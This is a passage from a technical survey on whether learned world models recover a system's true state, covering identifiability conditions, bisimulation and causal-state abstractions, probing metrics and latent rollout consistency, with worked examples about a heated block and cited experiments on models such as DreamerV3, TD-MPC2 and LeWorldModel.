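A planner also needs to predict the effects of its actions. Zhang, Guan and colleagues extend the theory to the linear system s′ = As + Ba + noise, in which the state, the action and the noise are Gaussian. The learner trains an encoder, which outputs the learned state u, and a predictor F(u, a) to minimize the squared distance between the predicted and actual next learned states, again with u constrained to be Gaussian.

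Two margins determine whether this recovers the system. The representation margin depends on R, the covariance matrix of As + Ba, which is the part of the next state that the current state and action determine. The eigenvalues of R give the share of variance that is predictable along different directions. If λ_max is the largest eigenvalue and λ_min the smallest, the margin is

λ_min − λ_max².

By the Hermite calculation, at most a fraction λ_max² of a curved feature's variance is predictable, so a positive margin means that every true direction is more predictable than any curved feature. For example, if position has eigenvalue 0.9 and temperature has eigenvalue 0.7, the margin is 0.7 − 0.9² = −0.11. The condition fails, and squared position is more predictable than temperature. If temperature's eigenvalue were 0.85, the margin would be 0.04 and the condition would hold. In the system without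 actions, all eigenvalues equal ρ², so the margin is always positive.

The behavior policy affects this margin through R. For instance, if a controller cancels every temperature deviation in one step, the next temperature is pure noise, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero and the margin is negative. With random heater settings, the same block could have a positive margin.

The action-variation margin measures how much the actions vary when the state stays the same. It is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the action given the state. It is zero for the thermostat from the first section, because the thermostat's setting is a fixed function of the temperature.

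If both margins are positive and the predictor is continuous, every optimal model recovers the state and the dynamics up to a common rotation or reflection, as defined in the first section. This holds for all states and actions, including those that rarely occur in the data, because a Gaussian distribution with a positive action-variation margin gives every region of states and actions some probability. Two continuous functions that agree throughout the data therefore agree everywhere. The result covers only the average next state, not the full distribution around it.

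### Errors on actions that were rarely tried

The guarantee for all actions holds only at an exact optimum. When the actions vary little, a model can come very close to the optimum and still be badly wrong about their effects.

Suppose the temperature follows T′ = 0.8T + 0.5a + noise, where a is the heater's deviation from its average setting, and the controller always chooses a = −T. In these data the average next temperature is 0.3T. A model that always predicts 0.3T, whatever the action, fits the data as well as the true equation does, although it implies that the heater has no effect. If the block is at T = 2 and someone sets a = 1, the next temperature will be 2.1 on average, but the model predicts 0.6.

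If the controller varies its setting slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around almost the same rule, the action-variation margin rises from 0 to 0.01 and the exact optimum identifies the heater's effect. But the false model's mean squared error is only about 0.0025, or roughly 0.3%, higher than the true model's. When heater settings vary around the same rule with a standard deviation of 1, the false model's excess error is 0.25, a hundred times as large.

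Zhang, Guan and colleagues prove that this factor holds in general. For any small excess training error δ, some predictor has exactly that error on the training distribution. On actions with unit variance around the policy's average choice, the same predictor's error is δ divided by the action-variation margin. If the policy adds random variation with standard deviation σ, the factor is 1/σ². They prove that such predictors exist, but don't establish how often training produces them.

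Their experiments suggest that the problem also occurs in trained networks. They used two-dimensional states and actions, four curved observation maps and 100,000 transitions per run. In one series, they changed how much the actions varied for a given state while keeping the overall distribution of actions the same. When the state fully determined the action, the models predicted accurately on the policy's own actions but made large errors on a wider range of actions, and could not separate the effect of the state from that of the action. Both problems diminished as the variation increased. The error in the learned state stayed low throughout, so an accurate latent state did not guarantee accurate predictions about actions.

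In another series of experiments, the researchers kept the actions fully random and varied how predictable the weaker direction of the state was. Errors in both the state and the dynamics fell as that direction became more predictable. The errors changed smoothly where the representation margin crossed zero, which is consistent with the condition being sufficient but not necessary. Recovery may therefore still succeed when the margin is slightly negative, and the error may not be small in practice even when the margin is slightly positive.

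The errors on untried actions also affected planning. A planner compared 210 six-step action sequences and chose the one whose predicted endpoint was closest to the goal. When actions varied little in the training data, the chosen sequences often ended far from their predicted endpoints. With enough variation, the average distance from the goal fell to nearly zero. These simulations satisfied the theory's assumptions of linear dynamics and observations that determine the full state. Zhang, Guan and colleagues leave nonlinear dynamics, partial observation and finite-sample guarantees to future work.

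## Bisimulation: recovering only the distinctions that affect behavior

The theorems so far concern recovering every state variable, or at least every variable in some group. A less demanding goal is to recover only the distinctions between states that affect something the user has chosen to track, such as a reward or an alarm. Bisimulation defines this goal exactly. Two states are equivalent if they have the same value of the tracked quantity now and the same probability of moving to each class of equivalent states.

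### States that behave alike

Let each state have a label, and let P(C | s) be the probability that the state after s lies in the set C. An equivalence relation on the states is a bisimulation if any two related states s and t

- have the same label, and
- satisfy P(C | s) = P(C | t) for every class C of related states.

Larsen and Skou introduced bisimulation for probabilistic systems in their 1989 paper *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*. Givan, Dean and Greig adapted it in 2003 to systems with actions and rewards. In their version, related states s and t must give the same reward for every action a, and P(C | s, a) must equal P(C | t, a).

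Only the total probability of moving to each class matters. Panangaden (2024), in *From bisimulation to representation learning via metrics*, gives an example in which one state has three successors, each with probability 1/3, and another has two, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. If two of the three successors behave like the more likely of the two, the original states can still be bisimilar. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (2025) uses an equivalent condition, which requires a way to draw the successors of s and t jointly, each with its correct probabilities, so that the two are always related.

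A system usually has many bisimulations. Keeping every state separate is always one of them, but it simplifies nothing. The coarsest bisimulation, which merges as many states as possible, is unique, so a learner can hope to recover its classes up to renaming.

### Computing the classes

Suppose a controller receives a reward of 1 for each step that the block spends at its destination. The system has four states.

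| State | Meaning | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | On the way, fan working | 0 | s₃ |
| s₂ | On the way, fan broken | 0 | s₄ |
| s₃ | At the destination, cool | 1 | s₃ |
| s₄ | At the destination, overheated | 1 | s₄ |

Partition refinement finds the coarsest bisimulation by starting with groups that are too large and splitting them when necessary.

1. Group the states by reward, which gives {s₁, s₂} and {s₃, s₄}.
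2. Check whether the members of each group move to every group with equal probabilities. Both s₁ and s₂ move to {s₃, s₄} with certainty, and both s₃ and s₄ stay there. No group needs splitting, so the procedure stops with two classes.

An encoder that outputs a single bit, "on the way" or "at the destination", therefore keeps everything that affects the reward. It also merges the overheated block with the cool one.

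Adding the label "hot" to s₄ changes the starting groups to {s₁, s₂}, {s₃} and {s₄}. Since s₁ moves to {s₃} and s₂ moves to {s₄}, the first group splits, leaving all four states separate. The label describes only the temperature at the destination, but the procedure also separates the fan's two conditions because they lead to different temperatures. Which states merge thus depends on what the user labels. A bisimulation can also merge some values of a variable while keeping others apart, whereas block recovery keeps or drops whole variables.

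The procedure separates two states only when every bisimulation with the given labels must separate them, so it produces the coarsest such bisimulation. With n states, it needs at most n − 1 splits. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gave an algorithm of this kind for systems with actions. It accepts any starting partition and can work from a description in terms of variables, without listing every state. According to *Minimising the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2024), the computation takes polynomial time and is fast in practice. But it requires the transition probabilities between the true states, which a learner with only images doesn't have.

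### Two chains with the same observations

Bisimulation concerns hidden states, and predictive equivalence concerns observations. Two small systems show the difference.

In chain A, the block moves from state x to state y, and then to danger or safety with probability one half each. In chain B, the block moves from x to either y₁ or y₂ with equal probability, and both produce the same sensor reading as y. From y₁ it always moves to danger, and from y₂ it always moves to safety. For example, in chain A a fuse may blow at random during the last step. In chain B, the fuse has either blown before that step or will not blow at all, but no sensor shows which.

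In both chains, the readings are "x, y, danger" half the time and "x, y, safety" half the time, so the chains are predictively equivalent.

| | Chain A | Chain B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of danger | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of danger after the reading y | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Is there a reachable state where danger is certain? | No | Yes |
| Could a better sensor give one step's warning? | No | Yes |

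The chains are not bisimilar. State y leads to danger with probability 1/2 and neither y₁ nor y₂ does, so the starting states move to different classes. *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Panangaden and Precup, 2009) uses a pair of systems with the same structure to prove that equal probabilities for all sequences do not imply bisimilarity.

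More recordings cannot separate the chains unless some action at y produces different readings in y₁ and y₂. The error bounds for finite hidden states do not apply to chain B, because they require any two states to differ in their distribution of single readings.

The ambiguity about when chance enters is general. In *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, Armstrong (2018) proves that for any finite number of steps, every POMDP has a deterministic counterpart in which all the uncertainty lies in the starting state. An agent cannot tell from its actions and observations over those steps which of the two it is in. In the deterministic counterpart of chain A, the hidden starting state already determines whether the block will end in danger.

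### Which safety claims carry over

Predictive equivalence preserves claims about the probability of sequences of readings, such as "danger occurs with probability at most 0.5" or "the alarm sounds before danger with probability at least 0.99". Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a standard language for describing such sequences. Two chains assign the same probabilities to all sequences exactly when they assign the same probability to every LTL formula.

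Other claims are about the probabilities that hold in a state the system might reach. For example, "with probability at least one half, the next state is one from which danger is certain" is true in chain B and false in chain A. This claim places one statement about probability inside another, so a list of sequence probabilities is not enough to determine whether it is true. The logic PCTL* includes both kinds of claim, and *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) cites the result that bisimilar states satisfy the same PCTL* formulas.

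Panangaden presents a much smaller language in which a formula is "true", a conjunction of two formulas, or "after action a, the next state satisfies φ with probability at least q". In the systems he considers, this language is enough to detect every difference, because two states are bisimilar if and only if they satisfy the same formulas.

The two equivalences coincide when each observation determines the state and the labels include everything the observations show. The sequence probabilities then determine the transition probabilities between all reachable states. It is also enough if the current state and the next observation together determine the next state, which is a weaker condition. Chain B fails this condition because, when the current state is x and the next reading is y, the block could be in either y₁ or y₂.

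If the labels include only the reward, bisimulation can instead be coarser than predictive equivalence. In the delivery example, a camera that shows the fan distinguishes s₁ from s₂, but the reward does not. Castro and colleagues similarly point out that sequences that record each state's exact identity distinguish states that differ only in name.

An observer who doesn't know the hidden state can keep a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state given the readings so far. The current belief, the action and the next reading determine the next belief exactly. Castro and colleagues prove that two beliefs are bisimilar exactly when they have equal sequence probabilities, provided the definition of bisimilarity compares what happens after each reading separately. In chain B, the belief after the reading y is 50–50 between y₁ and y₂, and it behaves exactly like y in chain A.

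The definition of bisimulation has to link each reading to what follows it. Suppose one machine shows a red light before danger and a green light before safety, and another does the reverse. In both machines, each color has probability one half, and so does each outcome. A definition that compared these probabilities separately would treat the machines as equivalent, although a red light means danger in only one of them.

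### The smallest predictors built from histories

If the data cannot determine the hidden states, a learner can define states by what the past implies about the future. Two histories belong to the same causal state if every possible future has the same probability after either one. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019) takes this definition from computational mechanics, which studies the structure of random processes. Despite the name, the definition uses only conditional probabilities, not interventions.

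Causal states are the coarsest grouping of histories that loses no predictive information. The current causal state, the action and the new observation together determine the next causal state, so the model's transitions have no hidden randomness. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues count the reward as part of the observation and prove that histories in the same causal state are bisimilar.

Applying this procedure to chain B produces chain A. All histories that end in the reading y imply the same distribution over futures, so they form a single causal state, from which danger has probability one half. An engineer could then correctly prove that the learned model has no reachable state in which danger is certain, even though the real system has one.

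There can also be more causal states than hidden states. In Model A from the section on finitely many hidden states, a noisy sensor is right 90% of the time. Starting from equilibrium, the probability that the next reading is bright is 0.66 after one bright reading, 0.682 after two and 0.684 after three. Each longer run of bright readings gives a slightly different probability, so two hidden states produce infinitely many causal states.

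Predictive state representations (PSRs) handle this case with a short list of numbers, the current probabilities of a few core tests. A test is a sequence of actions together with a sequence of observations that might follow. The probabilities of the core tests determine those of all other tests. According to Castro and colleagues, a POMDP never needs more core tests than it has hidden states. For the noisy sensor, a single number q, the probability that the next reading is bright, is enough.

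The coordinates of a PSR are probabilities of observable events, so their meaning is clear without matching hidden variables. But "the block is hot" is not an observable event here. Its current probability is (q − 0.3)/0.4, which equals 0.9 when q = 0.66, and deriving this formula requires the hidden model's sensor and transition probabilities. A PSR therefore only postpones the problem of identifying "hot" until someone needs to know whether the block is hot.

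Zhang, Lipton and colleagues learned approximate causal states from data by training a recurrent network to predict the next observation and reward. Such a network updates an internal state as each observation arrives, and after training they could sort these states into discrete groups. In small grid worlds, this produced a graph on which an ordinary shortest-path algorithm could plan.

### Causal ancestors of the reward

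When the state consists of known variables, a causal graph shows which ones to keep. These are the causal ancestors of the reward, meaning the variables that affect it directly, the variables that affect those, and so on. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) proves that keeping exactly these variables gives a bisimulation with respect to the reward. The paper on causal states contains a similar theorem.

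The reward depends only on its ancestors. The next value of each ancestor depends only on the current ancestors and the action, because any other variable that affected it would be an ancestor too. Two states with the same values for all ancestors therefore have the same reward and the same probabilities for the ancestors' next values, as the definition requires.

The abstraction has to keep the variables that affect future rewards as well as those that affect the current reward. In the cart-and-pole task, the current reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but future rewards also depend on the two velocities, so the abstraction includes them. As with IFactor, the abstraction drops a block's temperature unless it affects the reward, for instance by slowing the motor.

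Zhang, Lyle and colleagues find the reward's ancestors by comparing environments. They work with block MDPs, in which each observation determines its underlying state, and assume that variables do not affect one another within a time step. Each environment results from an intervention on a single variable. They use invariant causal prediction, which searches for a set of variables that predicts the target equally well in all environments. Suppose a lamp in one training room is on whenever the block is near its destination. A model that predicts the reward from the lamp will fail in a room where someone has changed the lamp, so the method rejects that model. After finding the reward's direct causes, the method searches for their causes in the same way.

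For a correct abstraction, the paper also bounds a learned transition model's error in a new environment. If the model's average error is δ in one environment, its error in another is at most δ + 2LW, where W is the distance between the two environments' distributions of abstract states and L limits how strongly the next state can vary with the current one. The method guaranteed to find the causal variables selects them from a given set. That guarantee doesn't extend to the encoder that the researchers train for images with a related objective.

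*Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same theorem to robots that perform several tasks in one environment. Its method, causal bisimulation modeling, learns the causal graph of the dynamics once and can reuse it for every task. For each task, it then learns which variables affect the reward and keeps those variables and their ancestors in the graph. To test whether one variable affects another, it compares predictions of the second made with and without the first.

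Errors in the graph can have large effects on the abstraction, because one wrong arrow can bring in a variable together with all of its ancestors. In simulated manipulation tasks, the researchers compared an explicit dynamics model, which predicts the next state directly, with an implicit one, which scores possible next states and selects the best. In an environment with several blocks, the explicit model got 87.5% of the graph's arrows right and the implicit model 90.5%. But when the researchers combined these graphs with the true causes of the reward, the explicit model correctly classified only 53% of the variables as relevant or irrelevant for picking up a block, compared with 96% for the implicit model.

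The smaller abstraction also made policies more robust. In a block-stacking task, a policy trained on it succeeded 74% of the time, both before and after the researchers replaced all irrelevant variables with noise. The same change reduced the success rate of a policy that used the full state from 31% to zero. The method requires a state that already consists of separate variables, and Wang and colleagues leave extending it to images for future work.

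Selecting variables does not always give the coarsest bisimulation. Suppose the reward depends only on the sum of two temperatures, and each temperature shrinks by a fifth at every step. Both temperatures are ancestors of the reward, so the causal abstraction keeps both. But the states (10, 30) and (20, 20) have the same sum now and at every later step, so the coarsest bisimulation merges them.

### States that are almost equivalent

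Bartoletti, Murgia and Zunino point out that exact bisimulation is not robust to small changes in the transition probabilities. If one state leads to danger with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.501, the definition distinguishes them as fully as it distinguishes a dangerous state from a safe one. Since a learner only estimates probabilities, hardly any two states in a learned model would be exactly bisimilar.

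A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no relation with a distance. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues use the version by Ferns and colleagues from 2004, which satisfies

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [(1 − γ)|r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γW(s, t, a)].

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of next states, which is the smallest average distance, measured by d itself, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The best achievable values of s and t, which are discounted sums of future rewards, differ by at most d(s, t)/(1 − γ).

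Let γ = 0.9, and suppose safety gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, while all other states give 0. The distance between danger and safety is then 1. The distance between y in chain A and y₁ in chain B is 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45, so their values differ by at most 4.5. They differ by exactly that much, since y has value 4.5 and y₁ has value 0. The starting states of the two chains both have value 4.05, but they are 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 apart because the outcome is settled earlier in chain B. Verification tools use related bounds to extend a proof about a small model to a larger system.

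Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, connected this theory to neural networks. They train an encoder with two losses, the error in the predicted reward and the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual distributions of the next latent state. Let L_R and L_P be the largest values of these losses over all states and actions. If the value of a policy changes by at most K per unit of distance in the latent space, its value in the learned model differs from its true value by at most

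(L_R + γK L_P)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, K = 10 and both losses equal to 0.01, the bound is 1. For comparison, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted return of 10. If both losses are zero, the encoder never merges two states in which such a policy has different values.

The bound requires the largest error over all states, which nobody can measure for a large system. Training instead reduces the average error, and Gelada and colleagues prove a corresponding bound that holds only on average over the states and actions the policy visits. Both bounds concern only value, and if the reward is constant, even an encoder that maps every state to the same point has zero loss.

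### Learning a bisimulation from histories

Later work trains for the bisimulation relation itself. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes VIBES, a method for partially observed systems. Its encoder maps the history of observations and actions to a latent state. The method aims to give two histories the same latent state only if they have the same reward probabilities and the same probability of leading to each group of equivalent histories.

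Training uses a reward model and two predictors of the next latent state. One, the dynamics model, receives only the current latent state and the action, while the other, the adversary, receives the whole history. If the adversary predicts better, the latent state lacks information that the history contains, and the objective penalizes the encoder for the gap.

If the reward depends on the block's position, the reward model forces the encoder to keep the position. If the encoder drops the speed, the adversary can still estimate it from earlier images and predict the next position better than the dynamics model can, so training pushes the encoder to keep the speed too. Training therefore favors keeping the causal ancestors of the reward without learning a causal graph.

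Freed and colleagues prove that with an ideal adversary the objective equals

C − Δ − M,

where C is a constant. Δ measures how much information the history holds about the reward and the next latent state beyond what the current latent state and action provide. M measures the errors of the dynamics and reward models. If some encoder and models make exact predictions, so that Δ and M are both zero, and the data cover all histories and actions, then every optimal encoder groups histories into a bisimulation.

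The theorem covers the ideal case of Δ = 0, which the actual encoder cannot reach because it adds a fixed amount of noise to its output. Even Δ = 0 would not imply that the encoder finds the coarsest bisimulation, since an encoder that kept the entire history would also have Δ = 0. The noise pushes the encoder to discard irrelevant details by limiting how much information the latent state can carry, but the researchers tested this effect only in experiments.

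They compared methods on six simulated control tasks with background videos, changing colors and a moving camera. The table shows the average return (total reward per episode) with background videos absent from training.

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 |
| HRSSM, an earlier bisimulation-based method | 599 |
| The VIBES network trained to reconstruct images | 417 |
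| DreamerV3, a widely used world model that reconstructs images | 277 |
| DBC, an earlier method based on a bisimulation metric | 68 |

Most of the advantage over reconstruction remained without the adversary. Freed and colleagues suggest that the adversary matters most when the images do not fully show the state. If they do, and the dynamics are deterministic, the adversary's term in the objective is constant and so has no effect.

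On two robot manipulation tasks with photographed rooms as backgrounds, VIBES performed about as well as a DreamerV3 model with three times as many parameters. The models' latent states differed more than their returns. For each image from the cube-lifting task, the researchers found the five images from other episodes with the most similar latent states. In DreamerV3, 41% of these showed the same room as the first image, compared with 8% in VIBES. An encoder that ignored the room entirely would give about 1%, so VIBES still kept some information about the background.

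In the Reacher task, VIBES appears to have merged states that differ physically, not only in scenery. Images with similar latent states often showed the same configuration of arm and target, but rotated around the arm's base. This rotation changes neither the reward nor the best sequence of joint movements, so merging these states is correct for the task. But if the latent state merged them completely, it could not be used to check a rule that the arm must stay out of one corner of the table.

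Freed and colleagues acknowledge that information irrelevant to one task may be essential for another, so a new reward requires a new representation. They cannot estimate Δ directly, and they give no bound on how much value a policy loses when Δ is above zero. A user therefore cannot tell directly from the training objective whether an encoder has merged two states that a safety requirement distinguishes.

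## Testing whether a trained model has recovered the state

Real training rarely meets the conditions of the theorems, so researchers also test trained models directly. They compare the learned state with the true one, which requires a system whose true state they know, usually a simulator.

### Correlations and probes

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) tests for componentwise recovery. It pairs each true coordinate with a different learned one and averages the absolute correlations of the pairs, using the pairing that makes this average largest.

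A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a true variable from the learned state while the world model stays frozen. Its usual score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variable's variance. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. A linear probe tests whether the variable is an affine function of the learned state, while a nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, tests whether the state contains the information in any form. Componentwise and block recovery are different goals, so *CausalVerse* (2025) and *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) report the MCC for the first and an R² over groups of variables for the second.

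The table gives the scores for five learned states of the block, assuming unlimited data and ideal probes. The position p and temperature T are independent standard Gaussian variables.

| Learned state | MCC | Linear R² for T | Nonlinear R² for T |
|---|---|---|---|
| (T, p) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (p, T) rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| (p, T³) | 0.89 | 0.60 | 1 |
| (p, T) rotated by the angle πr² | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1 |
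| (p, T²) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The distance-dependent rotation keeps all the information, yet its MCC is far lower than that of the state (p, T²), which cannot distinguish hot from cold. Cubing T is a valid componentwise map, but T³ gets less than a perfect score under ordinary correlation because the map is curved. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) mentions rank correlation as the usual alternative for nonlinear relationships, and rank correlation would give T³ a perfect score.

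Both measures are harder to interpret when the true variables are correlated. An encoder that outputs p and (p + T)/√2 has an MCC of 0.85 if position p and temperature T are independent and 0.97 if their correlation is 0.8, although it mixes them in the same way. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) derives this effect in general and shows that correlation between the true variables can also lower the score. With a correlation of 0.8, an encoder that outputs only position also gets an R² of 0.64 for temperature. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* therefore describes R² as a measure of predictability, not identifiability.

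The choice of probe can reverse a comparison between models. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) compares a new model with LeWorldModel on a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block. A linear probe recovered the block's angle more accurately from LeWorldModel, but a neural-network probe recovered it more accurately from the new model.

When nobody knows the true state, researchers sometimes compute the MCC between two training runs with different random seeds, as *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes. A high score is evidence only of statistical identifiability, since both runs may have learned the same wrong variables.

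### Information that the dynamics ignore or misuse

A probe tests only the encoder, so it can't detect errors in the dynamics model, which is a separate function of the same learned state. Suppose a model's learned state is exactly (p, T), but its dynamics keep T constant whatever the heater does. Every probe scores 1, yet the model never predicts that the block will overheat.

In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured both parts separately. They built PokeWorld, a simulation in which a robot finger pushes an object whose mass, drag and stiffness vary between episodes without changing its appearance. They first trained a network with labels to estimate each property from the raw observations, which showed how much of it could be recovered. Then they trained JEPA world models with different inputs and prediction targets.

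Receiving the touch sensor's readings did not make stiffness readable, but having to predict them did. A model that received touch but predicted only its own future representations had a linear R² of −0.01 for stiffness. A model that predicted touch without receiving it reached 0.43, and one that did both reached 0.50, compared with 0.78 for the network trained with labels. This is because a squared-error loss favours encoding a property only if the property changes the average of what the model has to predict. Stiffness hardly affects how the object moves but strongly affects the peak force at contact. Similarly, velocity has little effect on the next frame and much more on the sixteenth. In one setting, predicting 4 and 16 steps ahead as well as one step raised the R² for velocity from 0.30 to 0.64.

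To test whether predictions use a property correctly, Tan and colleagues compared how strongly the model's forecasts and the simulator's outcomes depend on it. The ratio is 1 if the forecast depends on the property as the physics does, and 0 if the forecast ignores it. Drag gave opposite results in two models:

- In the standard model with all sensors, the linear R² for drag was only 0.12 while the finger was touching the object. But the model's forecasts of how far a gliding object travels shortened with drag at almost exactly the right rate, with a ratio of 1.04.
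- Another model had extra training targets designed to make the properties readable. A linear probe read drag from it almost perfectly during glides, yet it predicted that objects with more drag would glide farther.

In the second model, the learned state also contained more information about the effects of pushes than the model's dynamics used. Tan and colleagues froze this state and trained new prediction heads on it. They measured the error in the predicted effect of a push on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the error from predicting no effect. The error was 0.34 for a head trained to predict future learned states and 0.19 for a head trained to predict the effect itself.

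PokeWorld is two-dimensional and uses small models of about five million parameters. Recordings of a real robot arm gave a similar result for inputs and targets. The current contact force was readable with an R² of 0.91 from an untrained network that received force readings. Training on visual targets alone reduced the R² to −0.16, while training on both visual and force targets left it at 0.88.

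### Latent rollout consistency

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, propose a definition that covers the encoder and the dynamics together. A world model is faithful if it meets two conditions once the encoder has received enough observations:

- **Dynamics equivariance.** The learned dynamics satisfy F(uₜ, aₜ) = uₜ₊₁. Predicting the next learned state gives the same result as letting the real system take the step and encoding the new observation.
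- **State sufficiency.** Whenever two learned states are equal, the true states are equal too.

The second condition rules out merging states as bisimulation does. Even together, the two conditions allow any invertible recoding of the state, so a faithful model does not show where 80 degrees lies in its learned coordinates.

Latent rollout consistency (LRC) measures the first condition. Starting from the first observation, the researchers applied the learned dynamics H times with the recorded actions, then computed the R² between the predicted learned states and those the encoder derived from the actual observations. A faithful model scores 100% at every H. An encoder that kept only the block's position could also score 100% if position evolved independently of temperature, so probes are still necessary for the second condition. Because every model has its own latent space, the researchers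 also decoded the predictions into physical units and scored those. The two scores ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

The first test of the measures used a cart-and-pole task, with the true simulator in place of a learned model. With noise added to the simulator's transitions, the probes' R² stayed at 1 while LRC and reward fell together. With noise added to the encoder instead, LRC could collapse while reward stayed high, so a low LRC does not always mean that control will fail.

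The main experiments covered three models. DreamerV3 reconstructs images and learns from rewards, TD-MPC2 learns from rewards without reconstructing images, and LeWorldModel does neither, so a separate planner has to choose its actions. Each model learned three tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart, and Reacher. One version of each model received the true state and another received images.

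| Model | Input | LRC after 10 steps | LRC after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | One image and true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWorldModel | True state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWorldModel | One image and true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned nearly the same reward whether its 30-step predictions were accurate or almost useless. Its learned policy and value estimates can make up for poor dynamics. When planning used only the learned dynamics, the version given true states still earned about 900 on the two swing-up tasks, while the version given images earned about 550 on the pendulum and 400 on the cart-pole.

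The claim in the paper's abstract that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment is too general. When LeWorldModel was given the true state, it solved the task and predicted 30 steps ahead almost perfectly, and a probe could read the velocities from its learned state with very small errors. LeWorldModel has no learned policy, so the planner had to rely on those predictions. The claim fits the image versions better, although some of them still predicted fairly accurately on Reacher.

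Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also examined a single large TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 tasks with true states as input. Across the tasks, reward was not significantly correlated with LRC after 30 steps (Spearman −0.11, p = 0.56), but with only 30 tasks, a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible. Individual tasks provide clearer evidence, since several, including most of those with a walking robot, had nearly maximal reward but an LRC close to zero.

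### Missing velocities and curved coordinates

Part of the gap between images and true states comes from velocity, which a single image does not show. Probe errors were mostly 0 to 7% for positions and 3 to 22% for velocities, as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. Supplying the true velocities along with the images did not help DreamerV3. In TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, it reduced the velocity error to 1 or 2% and improved predictions, but hardly changed rewards. Swinging up the pole takes longer than 30 steps, so predictions that are good for 30 steps may still be too short for planning.

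Another experiment ensured that the input contained all the information about the state. The researchers passed the true state of the cart and pole through a fixed invertible network and trained new models on the output. LeWorldModel solved the task with no mixing and with one layer, which is a linear map. It failed with two layers, which have a nonlinearity between them, although the input still determined the state exactly.

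The theorems on representation prediction address this kind of problem, but the experiment does not refute them. The LeJEPA theorem relies on a Gaussian constraint and on data from a particular random walk. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave the Gaussian term a weight of only 0.00001 in the models with state inputs, and they collected half the training data with an expert policy. Data of this kind also led to poor recovery in the LeJEPA tests on Reacher.

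### Maps and orbits

Similar gaps had already appeared in transformers, the networks behind most language models. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for trips between the pickup and dropoff points of Manhattan taxi rides. The true state is the current intersection and the destination. The models did very well on the usual tests. Almost 100% of their next turns were legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection in 91 to 99% of cases.

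Checking only whether a model's next move is legal is a weak test, because two different states can allow the same next moves for many turns. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classical result on finite automata, guarantees that some sequence of moves distinguishes any two different states, but that sequence may be long.

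They therefore tested whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same state. On a scale from 0 to 1, models trained on shortest paths scored 0.10, those trained on shortest paths with some random variation scored 0.05, and a model trained on random walks scored 0.50. In the previous section's terms, these models split equivalent states. A street map reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers over other streets. Routes from the true map, with random errors added at the same rate, gave a much more accurate reconstruction.

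The errors mattered once a trip departed from the model's route. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66% for the shortest-path model. Replacing 10% reduced it to 6%. The random-walk model was much more robust, perhaps because its training data covered more of the possible situations.

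*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests a transformer that learned to predict planetary orbits in simulated solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers trained it further on a small number of examples of some function of the true state, which consists of positions, velocities and masses, and observed how it extrapolated. They argue that this reveals more than a probe does, because a probe cannot determine which of several readable states the model uses. A model that relies on the true state should extrapolate in similar ways for orbits with similar states, and this one did not. After further training on gravitational forces, its outputs implied a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true state recovered Newton's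 law every time.

The same test on the board game Othello suggested that the models instead tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same legal next moves. This merges more states than bisimulation would, since two such boards can lead to different legal moves later.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to design choices. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise to the inputs during training and varied how many past positions the model could use.

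| Past positions available | Linear R² for gravitational force | Linear R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
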